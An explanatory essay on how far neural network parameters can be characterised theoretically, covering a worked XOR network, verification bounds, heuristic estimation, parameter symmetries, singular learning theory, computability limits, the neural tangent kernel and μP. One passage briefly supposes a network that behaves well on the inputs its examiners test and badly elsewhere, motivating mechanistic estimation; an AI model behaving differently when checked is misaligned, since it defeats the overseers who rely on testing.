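# Can the parameters of a neural network be characterised theoretically, and what can approximate analysis of its behaviour establish?

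## What would it mean to control or characterise a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear step. The multipliers and the added constants are the network's parameters. In a network of practical size, a training procedure sets them by starting from random values and adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots all work this way, and the largest networks have trillions of parameters. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every parameter, but it is much harder to work out from them what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about how far this can be done, and even about what would count as having done it.

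### A network with nine parameters

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a network small enough to work through on paper. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and passes both to two units. A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. With the textbook's weights the two activations are

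h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. (The textbook applies a ReLU to the output as well, which changes nothing while both inputs lie between 0 and 1.)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output column is the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both". A perceptron is an early kind of unit that only checks whether its weighted sum is above zero. It cannot compute XOR because no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. The hidden layer, the pair of units in the middle, solves this problem by sending (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point.

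This network has six weights and three biases, and two of the biases are zero. Its parameter space, the space of all possible settings, therefore has nine dimensions, and the network is one point in it. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, gives another point that represents the same function.

Jurafsky and Martin stipulate these numbers, whereas training has to find them. Training needs a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and a rule for reducing it. The usual rule is gradient descent, which the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* slides describe as taking small steps in the direction of steepest descent. Each step subtracts from each weight a small multiple of the rate at which the loss changes with that weight.

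Suppose training has found the right hidden layer, but the second output weight is −1 where it should be −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0, so the squared error is 1. One gradient step of size 0.1 on that example, changing only the two output weights, takes them from 1 and −1 to 0.6 and −1.2. The output on (1, 1) is now exactly 0, but the outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which were correct, have dropped from 1 to 0.6. The first output weight affects the output on three of the four inputs, so changing it to correct one also changes the other two.

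A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers in which every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where x is the layer's input, A is a table of weights, b is a list of biases and f is the activation function, and defines the network's function as the composition of its layers. This definition gives every MLP a definite mathematical meaning, though programmers usually expect more than this from the word "meaning".

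A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes a sequence, typically text split into fragments called tokens, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. It alternates two operations, each of which adds its result to the existing lists. Attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions, using attention weights that the network calculates from the current lists. A small MLP then processes each position separately. At the end, the softmax function converts the final scores into probabilities for the next token. Training fixes the parameters, but the attention weights still vary with the text, which is one reason that methods built for analysing MLPs do not apply directly to transformers.

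### Three things "control" can mean

One aim is to predict what training will produce from the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes calling it learning mechanics. The theory mostly predicts coarse aggregate statistics. For the XOR network, it might give the fraction of random starting points from which training succeeds, or how fast the loss falls, but not the individual weights. Simon and colleagues consider this level of detail appropriate because a theory that captured every detail would be as complex as the system it describes.

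Another aim is to guarantee how a trained network will behave given its final weights, however they came about. This requires a precise statement of what the network is supposed to do, and for many tasks nobody has one. Bollig points out that it is enormously hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. People can specify narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image never change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

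The last is to state what the network computes in a form a person can follow. Bollig's notes give two small networks, each with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. In the first, the weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and a few lines of algebra show that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it approximates the maximum only for some inputs. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but for (−3, −2) all three hidden units output zero and it returns 0.07 instead of a value near −2. A reader who saw only the first three examples might well conclude that the network always approximates the maximum, and would be wrong about a whole region of inputs.

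Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, mostly want this third thing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts two grounds for believing a model's prediction: the model's track record, and the content of the explanation its internal mechanisms provide.

In practice, a researcher can achieve one of these ambitions without the others. Someone may understand the training code completely and have no idea how the resulting network works. It may also be possible to get guarantees about a network's behaviour, or at least good estimates, without an explanation that people can read. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is relying on this. Its *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation of a network as an object for an algorithm to use, which could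 be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

### Kinds of statement

The XOR network is simple enough to illustrate every kind of claim that people make about large networks. Its inputs can now be any two numbers between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. When s is below 1, the second unit is off and the output is y = s. When s is above 1, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. So as s goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

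That short case analysis proves that y lies between 0 and 1 for every input in the square, and that y reaches both values. Testing inputs one by one could not have proved this, because there are infinitely many.

A sound bound takes less computation. Since s lies between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − 2h₂ must lie between −2 and 2. This bound is proved, but it is four times as wide as necessary because the calculation allows h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1, which never happens. A tighter bound requires tracking how the units vary together. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* identifies this as the basic problem with proofs about large networks, because they must allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and assume the worst about each. The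 post places proofs about a network's accuracy on a scale from checking every possible input, which gives the tightest possible bound but is extremely long, to observing that accuracy is at least 0%.

Sampling estimates the network's average output by running it on inputs drawn uniformly at random from the square and averaging the results, without using anything inside the network. The true average is 2/3, and an estimate from a hundred draws will typically miss it by about 0.024. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The method works for a network of any size, if the inputs of interest come from the distribution sampled.

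The same average can also be estimated from the weights, without running the network. The sum s has mean 1 and variance 1/6. Treating s as Gaussian (bell-shaped), which is false but not far off, standard formulas give an average of about 1.001 for h₁ and 0.163 for h₂. The estimate for y is then 0.675, an error of less than 0.01. A cruder calculation that puts only the mean through the network, ignoring the variance, gives 1. Neither calculation shows how large its error is. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses "heuristic" in this sense, for a quantitative approximation that need not have a rigorous justification, and accepts that such estimates may need revising when someone points out structure they left out.

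The Alignment Research Center calls estimates of this sort mechanistic. They must not rely on the assumption that a network treats untested inputs as it treats tested ones. In the Center's deliberately extreme example, a simple argument from the weights suggests that a network's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0. Someone then runs a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results don't change the estimate for the other inputs until someone finds a reason in the weights for those outputs to agree. This looks perverse for an ordinary function, but it makes more sense if the worry is that a network might behave well on the inputs its examiners happen to try and badly on others.

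Finally, a network can be characterised by describing the algorithm it implements. The description "it computes XOR" is correct and readable but covers only four inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), where XOR is undefined, the network outputs 1. The description "it returns 1 minus the distance of the sum of the inputs from 1" holds across the unit square and beyond it, but not when the sum is negative. A description can be accurate on one set of inputs and wrong on another, so it needs to state which inputs it covers, just as a theorem does.

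The distinction between worst-case and average-case claims applies to all of these. The claim that y is at least 0.1 fails in the worst case, since y is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it holds on 99% of the square. A hundred random tests would all pass about 37% of the time. Average-case claims can also be proved. Integration proves that the average output is 2/3, and any proved bound on accuracy is an average-case result, because accuracy is an average over inputs.

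"Average" is also ambiguous. It can mean an average over inputs with the weights fixed, which physicists call quenched, or an average over random draws of the weights, which they call annealed. Suppose the XOR network kept its hidden layer but drew its two output weights at random from a distribution symmetric about zero. Averaged over all such networks, the output is 0 for every input. That doesn't help someone who has the particular network with weights 1 and −2, whose average output over inputs is 2/3. Much of deep learning theory works with averages over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the weights of one given network and estimates its average output over random inputs. It averages over weights only when scoring the method. Each estimate is therefore about a single network,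 but the theorem about accuracy covers typical random networks and gives no guarantee for any particular trained one.

### Complexity without secrecy

As Simon and colleagues put it, the obstacle to understanding neural networks, which are often called black boxes, is "not opacity, but complexity". Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, but their own engineers have all the numbers and face the same difficulty. The architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which is more access than researchers have in most other sciences. But these ingredients interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways, and no one has yet found a simple way to characterise the data, even though anyone can inspect each example. The single gradient step above showed the coupling with two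 weights and three inputs.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that we can understand how a network learns without understanding how the trained network works. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that some skills cannot be reduced to a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid losing by following three rules. No such list is known for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which stalled at around 100,000 free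 parameters and produced nothing a person could interpret. Recognising objects depends heavily on arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them.

This is a conjecture with some evidence behind it, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks make sense. The argument is also stronger for the information a network stores than for how it uses that information. A telephone directory hardly compresses, for example, but one sentence explains how to look up a number. The length of the parameter list can't show whether a trained network divides in that way, into a large store of facts and a modest procedure for consulting it.

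## Why is it so hard to describe or set the parameters directly?

Almost nobody expects to have a theory that follows every weight from its random starting value to its final one, though such a theory would answer most questions about a network. The main reason is the learning dynamics, which Simon and colleagues call nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. The dynamics are already nonlinear and coupled in a model with only two weights.

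The function f(x) = abx multiplies its input by b and then by a, with no activation function. If the correct output is x, training has to make ab equal to 1, and we can use (ab − 1)² as the loss. Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to −b(ab − 1), and b at a rate proportional to −a(ab − 1). These rates are nonlinear because they contain products of the unknowns, even though the output is just a multiple of the input. They are coupled because each depends on both a and b. High dimension makes the problem harder, because a network with a billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of them, and in principle any pair can interact.

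Mathematicians can solve some systems of this kind. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes an exact solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for networks that only multiply matrices. If the inputs are standardised and the starting weights line up with the main directions in the data, the equations separate and the network learns each direction at its own rate. Activation functions between the layers prevent this separation, and describing the nonlinear networks used in practice exactly remains an open problem.

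The data cause as much difficulty as the dynamics. In the two-weight model, the data enter the equations through a single number, the ratio of output to input. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for photographs or text. Simon and colleagues suspect that models often learn from a small set of statistics, but finding that set is one of their open research directions.

People also usually can't choose the weights themselves instead of training the network. They can for XOR, because the function fits on one line, but nobody has a formula for telling dogs from cats from which to work out the weights. Simon and colleagues remark that this difficulty is why people invented deep learning. Most theorists therefore study coarser quantities, sometimes in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

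### Different weights, same function

Individual weights may also be the wrong thing to predict, because much of the information in them has no effect on the network's behaviour. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input. A hidden ReLU layer has many such symmetries.

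Some parameter settings compute the same function because they differ only in the order of a layer's units. In the XOR network, for example, the two hidden units can swap places along with their weights. The output stays the same because the layer's contribution to it is a sum over the units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 256 units has 256! possible orders, or about 10⁵⁰⁷.

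Others come from rescaling. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α therefore multiplies its activation by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. In the XOR network, the first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weight 1. Changing these to 10, 10 and 0.1 does not change any output. Each unit can be rescaled independently, so the parameters of a layer of 256 units can vary continuously in 256 independent directions without changing the function. The XOR network has two such directions, so its nine parameters have at most seven degrees of freedom.

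A single weight therefore means little on its own. A unit with an outgoing weight of only 0.1 may matter as much as any other if its incoming weights are large.

Reordering and rescaling leave the function unchanged at every parameter setting. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies further symmetries that exist only at some settings. The XOR network can have one if its inputs stay inside the unit square. Its first hidden unit then never switches off, so raising that unit's bias from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.5 to the output, and an output bias of −0.5 cancels it. Outside the square the two versions can differ: when the inputs sum to −0.2, the original returns 0 and the altered network returns −0.2. The number of parameters that matter thus depends on the inputs as well as the weights. In a deep network every inner unit has restricted inputs, since it receives only what the previous layer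 can output. Theorists have an upper bound on the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways that tiny parameter changes can alter the function. They conjecture, but have not proved, that almost all settings without hidden symmetries reach this bound.

Conversely, networks that behave almost identically can need very different weights. For example, a function that is zero everywhere except for one tiny, very steep spike is almost the zero function. A network can compute the zero function with every weight at zero, but it needs some large weights to produce the steep spike.

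### Measuring degeneracy

In the model f(x) = abx, only the product ab affects the output, so the two parameters give only one degree of freedom. Every setting on the curve ab = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1), gives f(x) = x, which is a simple example of degeneracy. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve training ends. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews conserved quantities like this one and what they show about learning.

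If the right output is always 0, the loss becomes a²b², and its minima form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, that cross at the origin. Classical statistics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point with a bowl around it, as a² + b² does. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, drops that assumption. It concerns the volume of settings whose loss is close to the minimum, and how fast that volume shrinks as the allowed gap from the minimum narrows. For the two losses here, with a and b each between −1 and 1, we can calculate both using school calculus.

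| Permitted error ε | Share of settings with a² + b² ≤ ε | Share of settings with a²b² ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, so does the share for the bowl. The share for a²b² falls by a factor of 5.9 and then 7.1, creeping up towards 10, the square root of 100. In general, the volume of parameter space within ε of the optimum follows the law

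V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, accounts for the slow logarithmic correction. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so twice the learning coefficient works as an effective number of parameters.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to the neighbourhood of one trained solution. It also interprets the exponent λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small permitted error is halved. For the loss a²b⁴, λ is only 1/4 at the origin, so one parameter can be more degenerate than another.

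Counting a network's parameters is a poor substitute for describing them, because the count cannot explain why networks do well on new data. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, including random ones. The learning coefficient, λ, can explain performance on new data for a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every parameter setting. The learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n after n examples. Among solutions that fit equally well, its probability concentrates on those with the smallest λ. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as choosing between algorithms with equal loss, and *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) extends the mathematics to Turing machines.

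Networks are actually trained by gradient descent, and it is not known whether this favours the same solution. Levine also cautions that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution does what the network's designers intended, since a shortcut that works on the training data but fails elsewhere may have the smaller coefficient.

### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by shaking the trained network. Their procedure starts at the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of examples, adds random noise, and pulls the weights gently back towards where they started. The estimate is

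λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss while shaking − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. The noise is set so that, apart from the pull, the weights visit each setting with probability proportional to exp(−(n / log n) × loss). For the bowl a² + b², this gives each weight a variance of log n / 2n. The average loss is then log n / n and the estimate comes out at 1, as it should. In a highly degenerate network most of the shaking has little effect on the loss, so the estimate is low.

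Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose exact values Aoyagi had derived. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though most runs had the same training loss of zero. Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so the estimates can only be used to compare similar networks. Researchers have also seen the estimate jump at distinct moments during training, apparently when new internal structure forms, but Levine notes that most of this evidence comes from relatively small networks.

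Exact values of the learning coefficient are still rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the few solved cases and adds upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks with polynomial activation functions. At certain singular points, the coefficient is exactly half of the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetries, though one might expect it to be unusually low there. Symmetry therefore accounts for all the degeneracy that the coefficient measures at those points.

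In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that finds the learning coefficient exactly for any polynomial in two parameters. They apply it to networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and find that adding layers can lower the coefficient. For example, if the correct output is 0 and the network multiplies its input by a single weight w in each of L layers, the loss is w²ᴸ and the coefficient is 1/(2L). A deeper network of this kind is "simpler" by this measure because each added layer makes the loss flatter near w = 0.

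Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also point out that the standard sampler comes with no guarantee that it converges to the right answer. Experience bears them out to some extent:

- *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients, and those that adapt their step size to each parameter did better.
- The five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed tuning to keep the sampler numerically stable, and ended up with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003.
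- *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) looked for a range of settings over which the estimate stayed level, then ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

A stable estimate can still be wrong, although looking for a level stretch is sensible practice. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative measure, the volume of nearby parameter settings that give outputs close to those of the given network. Estimating this volume takes only a few samples instead of long sampling runs, and the network need not be at a minimum of the loss.

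### How many directions training needs

Older evidence comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), in which Li, Farkhoor and colleagues restricted training to a random flat subspace through the starting weights. They raised the number of dimensions until the network reached 90% of its normal performance, and called that number the intrinsic dimension. A network with 199,210 parameters that classified handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions. A random subspace that small will usually miss a solution unless solutions are plentiful, so the experiment suggests that the set of good settings has more than 198,000 dimensions.

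Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough for the language model RoBERTa to reach 90% of full performance on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. LoRA, a method published in 2021 and now in common use, uses this observation by letting each weight matrix change in only a few directions.

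The 200 numbers describe only a change to the pretrained weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. The directions in the subspace also involve all the parameters, so setting 200 individual weights and ignoring the others would not work. The intrinsic dimension measures how many directions a search needs from a given starting point, whereas the learning coefficient describes the region around the point where the search ended. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links the coefficient to storage. For a fixed tolerance in the loss, the number of bits needed per parameter grows linearly with the local coefficient, so a more degenerate network can be rounded more coarsely.

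### Limits on what training can find

Nobody would need to understand the weights if an algorithm could reliably find a network with the desired properties. One such property is stability, which means that a tiny change to the input does not change the label. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that for some classification problems, accurate and stable ReLU networks exist, but training with a fixed architecture cannot produce one.

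The proof uses labels that alternate in stripes along the first input coordinate. One stripe runs from 1/2 to 1, the next from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on, until the hundredth is only about 0.0001 wide. In the example points, the second coordinate also reveals the label, since it is 0 for one label and a tiny number δ for the other. A small network can multiply the second coordinate by 1/δ and get every example right. But a change of size δ to the input erases that difference and leaves only the stripes. Along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network of fixed size can change slope only a limited number of times, so with enough stripes the network must get some of them wrong. A larger network, whose size depends on the data, can fit all the stripes and remain both accurate and stable.

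Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no method with a fixed architecture will cure instability, including adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately disturbed inputs. Their theorem establishes this for problems they construct, under conditions far from ordinary practice. The number of examples must exceed a constant times the product of the hidden layers' widths (each plus one) raised to the power 3/2. Ignoring the constant, that is about a billion examples for two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10⁴⁵ for ten such layers. They prove that the larger network is stable only for changes of at most about n⁻⁴, where n is the number of examples, again ignoring constants. For a million examples that is 10⁻²⁴, whereas the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004 of its range. Many experiments have shown that real image classifiers are unstable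 too. A plausible reason, based on the theorem, is that training picks up features which predict well but which a small disturbance destroys. The theorem does not prove that this happens in real classifiers.

Their other main theorem shows that for any fixed architecture and any algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, there are training sets for which a nearly optimal network exists but the algorithm's probability of failing to compute the network's outputs is as close to 1/2 as one likes. The result depends on the assumption that the algorithm never receives the exact training data, only better and better approximations. It can therefore never tell a very small δ from zero, and the best network differs between the two cases. Bastounis and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that computers round even a number like 1/3. But many datasets consist of whole numbers that a computer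 stores exactly, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) considers whether an algorithm can recover a network from examples of its behaviour when the weights can be any computable real numbers. It proves that, for any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm cannot recover exactly, whichever examples it receives. The tiny, steep spike described earlier suggests why. An algorithm working with real numbers has to respond continuously to its data, and examples from the spike are almost indistinguishable from examples of the zero function. The algorithm must therefore return nearly the same weights for both, although the spike needs much larger ones.

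Most of this difficulty disappears once the requirements are relaxed. If a small error is acceptable, an algorithm exists that fits the training data of every such network to within that error. With a limit on the size of the weights, the guarantee extends to inputs near the training examples. Exact recovery from suitably chosen examples is possible if all weights and data are integers, which covers the rounded numbers that digital computers store. But when the original real-valued problem is not computable, no algorithm can determine in general where the rounded version accurately represents it. Boche and colleagues say it is unclear how far non-computability limits performance in practice.

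The positive results don't provide a practical way to find the parameters either. The algorithm behind the approximate guarantee goes through all networks with rational weights one by one until it finds one that fits. It will eventually finish, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will do so in a useful amount of time, and training is NP-complete for certain architectures.

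## What can theory predict without following every parameter?

A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without knowing where any molecule is. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is derived in the limit of infinitely many particles, yet it describes real gases well. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar laws for aggregate properties of neural networks, such as the loss or the speed of learning. The learning coefficient is also an aggregate property, and Simon and colleagues think the researchers who study it share their goal but use different tools.

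The case for learning mechanics draws on simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, on limits of infinite network size, and on laws found by measurement. It also draws on rules for settings such as the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) and on behaviour that recurs across very different networks. These lines of work predict different things, and some apply only to networks that nobody would use in practice.

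### Networks without activation functions

Take the two-weight model f(x) = abx again, but let the correct output be s times x. If a and b start out equal and the gradient steps are very small, one equation describes the product u = ab:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The time scale τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. While u is close to zero, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Its growth slows to a stop as it approaches s, so the curve of u over time is S-shaped.

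Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks with many units but no activation functions. The training data enter through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s, its singular value. If the inputs are standardised and the starting weights are aligned, as before, each mode follows its own copy of the equation.

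Suppose one mode has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001. The stronger mode reaches half its final value at time 1.04τ. By then the weaker one has reached only 0.008, less than 1% of its final value, and it doesn't reach half until 3.45τ. The network learns modes with larger singular values first because early growth is exponential, so a difference in rate compounds. The loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus between them.

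Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that related items tend to share features. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, even though the derivation requires aligned weights. It also came close for a network with a curved activation function, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the problem. Nonlinear networks can compute functions that no linear network can, such as XOR, but Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The order of learning thus seems to hold for more kinds of networks than the exact timing does.

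### The neural tangent kernel

Another simplification keeps the activation functions but treats the output as if it depended linearly on the parameters. If θ is the list of parameters and θ₀ their starting values, the linearised network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output on x changes with each parameter at the start. For f(x) = abx, starting from a = b = 1, this gives (a + b − 1)x. If both weights move to 1.1, the true output is 1.21x and the linearised one is 1.2x. If both move to 2, the outputs are 4x and 3x, so the approximation is only good near the starting point.

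A linearised network is much easier to analyse, because its training depends on the data through a single function of pairs of inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much a gradient step that corrects the output on x′ also changes the output on x. For example, the earlier gradient step on the XOR network changed only the two output weights, so the gradient for each input is its pair of hidden activations, (2, 1) for the input (1, 1) and (1, 0) for the input (0, 1). The kernel is 2² + 1² = 5 for (1, 1) with itself and 2 for (1, 1) with (0, 1). The step changed the two outputs in the same ratio, by 1 and 0.4.

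The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network, but Jacot and colleagues prove that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, where it depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the random starting weights. For squared error, the gap between the network's output and the target splits into components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. Given the network's random starting function, the theory predicts its output at any time in training, even for inputs outside the training set. Simon and colleagues report that later work accurately predicts the expected error on new data from the kernel and the structure of the inputs.

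This prediction is unusually detailed, but it concerns networks whose hidden units hardly learn. Suppose a layer has n units and the output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. A gradient step changes each unit's activation by about 1/√n, so after the division each unit changes the output by about 1/n. Together, the n units change the output by about 1. With a million units, the output moves by roughly 1 while each activation moves by roughly a thousandth, so the units keep responding to the same things as they did at the start.

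Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. They illustrate it with Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the text around it. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states remain essentially random. In a different infinite-width limit, which allows the hidden units to learn, their lists form separate groups for cities and states.

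*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that essentially any model, not just a wide network, will stay close to its linearisation if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. This is called lazy training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a network with 200 hidden units in which the weights barely move when the output is multiplied by 30, even though the loss falls. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and line up with the features of the target function. Lazy networks often need more data than networks that learn features, so the kernel theory tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. The theory may suit fine-tuning better, since there is some evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning.

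### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Theorists can get the hidden units of a wide network to learn by dividing its output by the width n instead of √n. Each activation then has to change by about 1 to change the output by about 1. Yang and Hu consider a family of rules for how the starting weights and learning rate should depend on width. They prove that any rule that lets the network learn without diverging leads, at infinite width, to either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers training times that do not grow with the width. This work led to the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations diverging.

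*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned μP into a practical method for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate. It explains the idea with a sum of n independent random numbers multiplied by a constant c. The sum typically has size √n, so the best c shrinks as n grows. But if we write c = α/√n, the best α stays almost the same, so we can find it with a small n and reuse it with a large one.

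μP does this separately for each kind of weight. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, and a gradient step tends to change its n weights in ways that reinforce each other, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. The embedding, which stores a list of numbers for each token, involves no sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. For Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, making a network eight times wider requires these changes:

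| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 8 | divided by 8 |
| Output layer | divided by 64 | divided by 8 |

Under the standard rules, the best learning rate for an image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the rate that was best at width 128 was also best at 8,192. In the largest test, the researchers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings of OpenAI's GPT-3. The rerun also used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, which may explain part of the gap.

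The same experiment shows how little we can infer about particular behaviour from a model's loss. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model tuned with μP got 73.5% right and the rerun got 70.8%. With several examples, the μP model did worse despite its lower loss, at 74.7% against 77.1%. Nobody could have predicted that reversal from the two losses, because a loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and two models with the same average can fail on quite different inputs.

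*Tensor Programs V* makes a similar distinction between the best learning rate, a "coarse" variable that settles quickly as width grows, and the network's function, a "fine" detail that settles much more slowly. If the function settled as quickly, there would be no reason to transfer the learning rate to a large network, because the small one would already compute the same function. The theory predicts how the best learning rate changes with width, but researchers still have to find its value by experiment.

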